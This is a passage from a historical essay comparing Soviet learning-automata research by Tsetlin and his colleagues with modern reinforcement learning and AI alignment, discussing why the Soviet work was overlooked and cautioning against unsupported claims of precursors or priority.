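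The most likely indirect route is the mathematics of training. Linear reward–inaction, the learning scheme that ignores penalties, raises the probability x of action 1 by α(1 − x) when action 1 is rewarded and lowers it by αx when action 2 is rewarded. Developers train many language models with *policy-gradient* methods, which change the model in proportion to the reward and to the derivative of the logarithm of the chosen action's probability. With two actions, this derivative with respect to x is 1/x for action 1 and −1/(1 − x) for action 2. If the step size is αx(1 − x), a reward of 1 changes x by α(1 − x) for action 1 and by −αx for action 2, the same changes as in linear reward–inaction.

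But this scheme originated outside Moscow. Narendra and Thathachar report that mathematical psychologists considered it first, and that Shapiro and Narendra later conceived it independently and introduced it to engineers. Since two groups in the same country arrived at the same formula separately, a match between a Soviet result and a modern one is poor evidence that anyone borrowed it.

The Tsetlin machine has a more direct connection with AI safety. *The Tsetlin Machine* argues that people can check the machine's rules more easily than they can check a neural network, which could matter in safety-critical fields such as medicine. This argument is about how readable a trained system is, and it does not draw on the Soviet results about groups whose members have conflicting interests.

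### Explanations for the gap

Language was little barrier for specialists, who had translated journals by the mid-1960s and a translated book by 1973. It may have mattered more to later readers, since Varshavsky's monograph was in Russian and the popular book by Varshavsky and Pospelov appeared in English only in 1988. Different spellings also make the papers harder to find, since some catalogues list Tsetlin as Cetlin.

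The research continued after Tsetlin's early death, in Stefanuk's radio papers and Varshavsky's books, but it had lost the person who brought the mathematicians, engineers and physiologists together. Tsetlin also died before Soviet and Western AI researchers were in closest contact. Kirtchik describes a 1975 conference in Tbilisi that drew 220 foreign scientists, and a Soviet delegation's 1977 tour of American laboratories. Cooperation slowed at the end of the decade, after the invasion of Afghanistan and the exile of the physicist Andrei Sakharov.

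Divisions between research communities, both in the Soviet Union and in the West, probably mattered more. Soviet AI moved away from simple automata. Kirtchik shows that Pospelov took from Tsetlin the idea of control through local interaction, but by 1969 he was arguing that a machine could adapt to an unexplored environment only if it contained a model of the outside world, which Tsetlin's "small animal" lacks. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, later famous for their theory of statistical learning, did not belong to the Academy's AI bodies. In the West, Narendra and Thathachar largely left aside the literature on two-armed bandits because its approach was "rather different", although it dealt with the same basic problem.

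The change in methods is the best-supported explanation. A linear tactic automaton chooses among a few actions in a single situation and gets its reward or penalty immediately. Most of the survey by Kaelbling and colleagues is about learners that move between many situations and may be rewarded long after the action that earned the reward. Neural networks later extended such learning to far more situations than anyone could list. People building or studying these systems had little practical reason to read about memory depth.

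Alignment researchers may also have missed less by overlooking the Soviet work than its similarities to their own suggest. One of their central problems is that a reward can measure the wrong thing, and Tsetlin's theory had no way to represent this problem.

### The trouble with precursors

Historians of science often object to the search for precursors, because picking out whatever resembles a modern idea in older texts can easily obscure what their writers were trying to do. Kirtchik describes an apparent precursor, a 1961 story by the Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov. In it, 1,400 people at a congress of mathematicians pass 0s and 1s to one another in a stadium according to fixed rules, and afterwards learn that they have translated a Portuguese phrase into Russian. The philosopher John Searle published a very similar argument in 1980, now known as the Chinese room. Calling Dneprov a precursor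 of Searle overlooks the Soviet dispute about "thinking machines" to which his story belonged.

The same objection applies to Tsetlin, who wanted to understand how simple parts can produce the behaviour of an animal or a society, not how people could keep control of machines more capable than themselves. Soviet cybernetics also produced so many papers that a determined reader could probably find a forerunner for almost any modern concern, and would have no reason to mention the papers that don't resemble modern work.

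One can reply that comparing two results requires no claim about influence or about what Tsetlin intended. The formula for the length of an automaton's visit holds in every Bernoulli bandit, regardless of who derived it or who has read it. Reading the original work can also recover details that later summaries dropped, such as Tsetlin's one-half condition.

This reply justifies only comparisons that state their assumptions. It does not support Levin's claim that Western specialists repeated the Soviet ideas under the name of multi-agent systems. A claim of priority needs evidence that the results were the same and that the Soviet ones came first, and a claim of influence also needs evidence that somebody had read the Soviet work.
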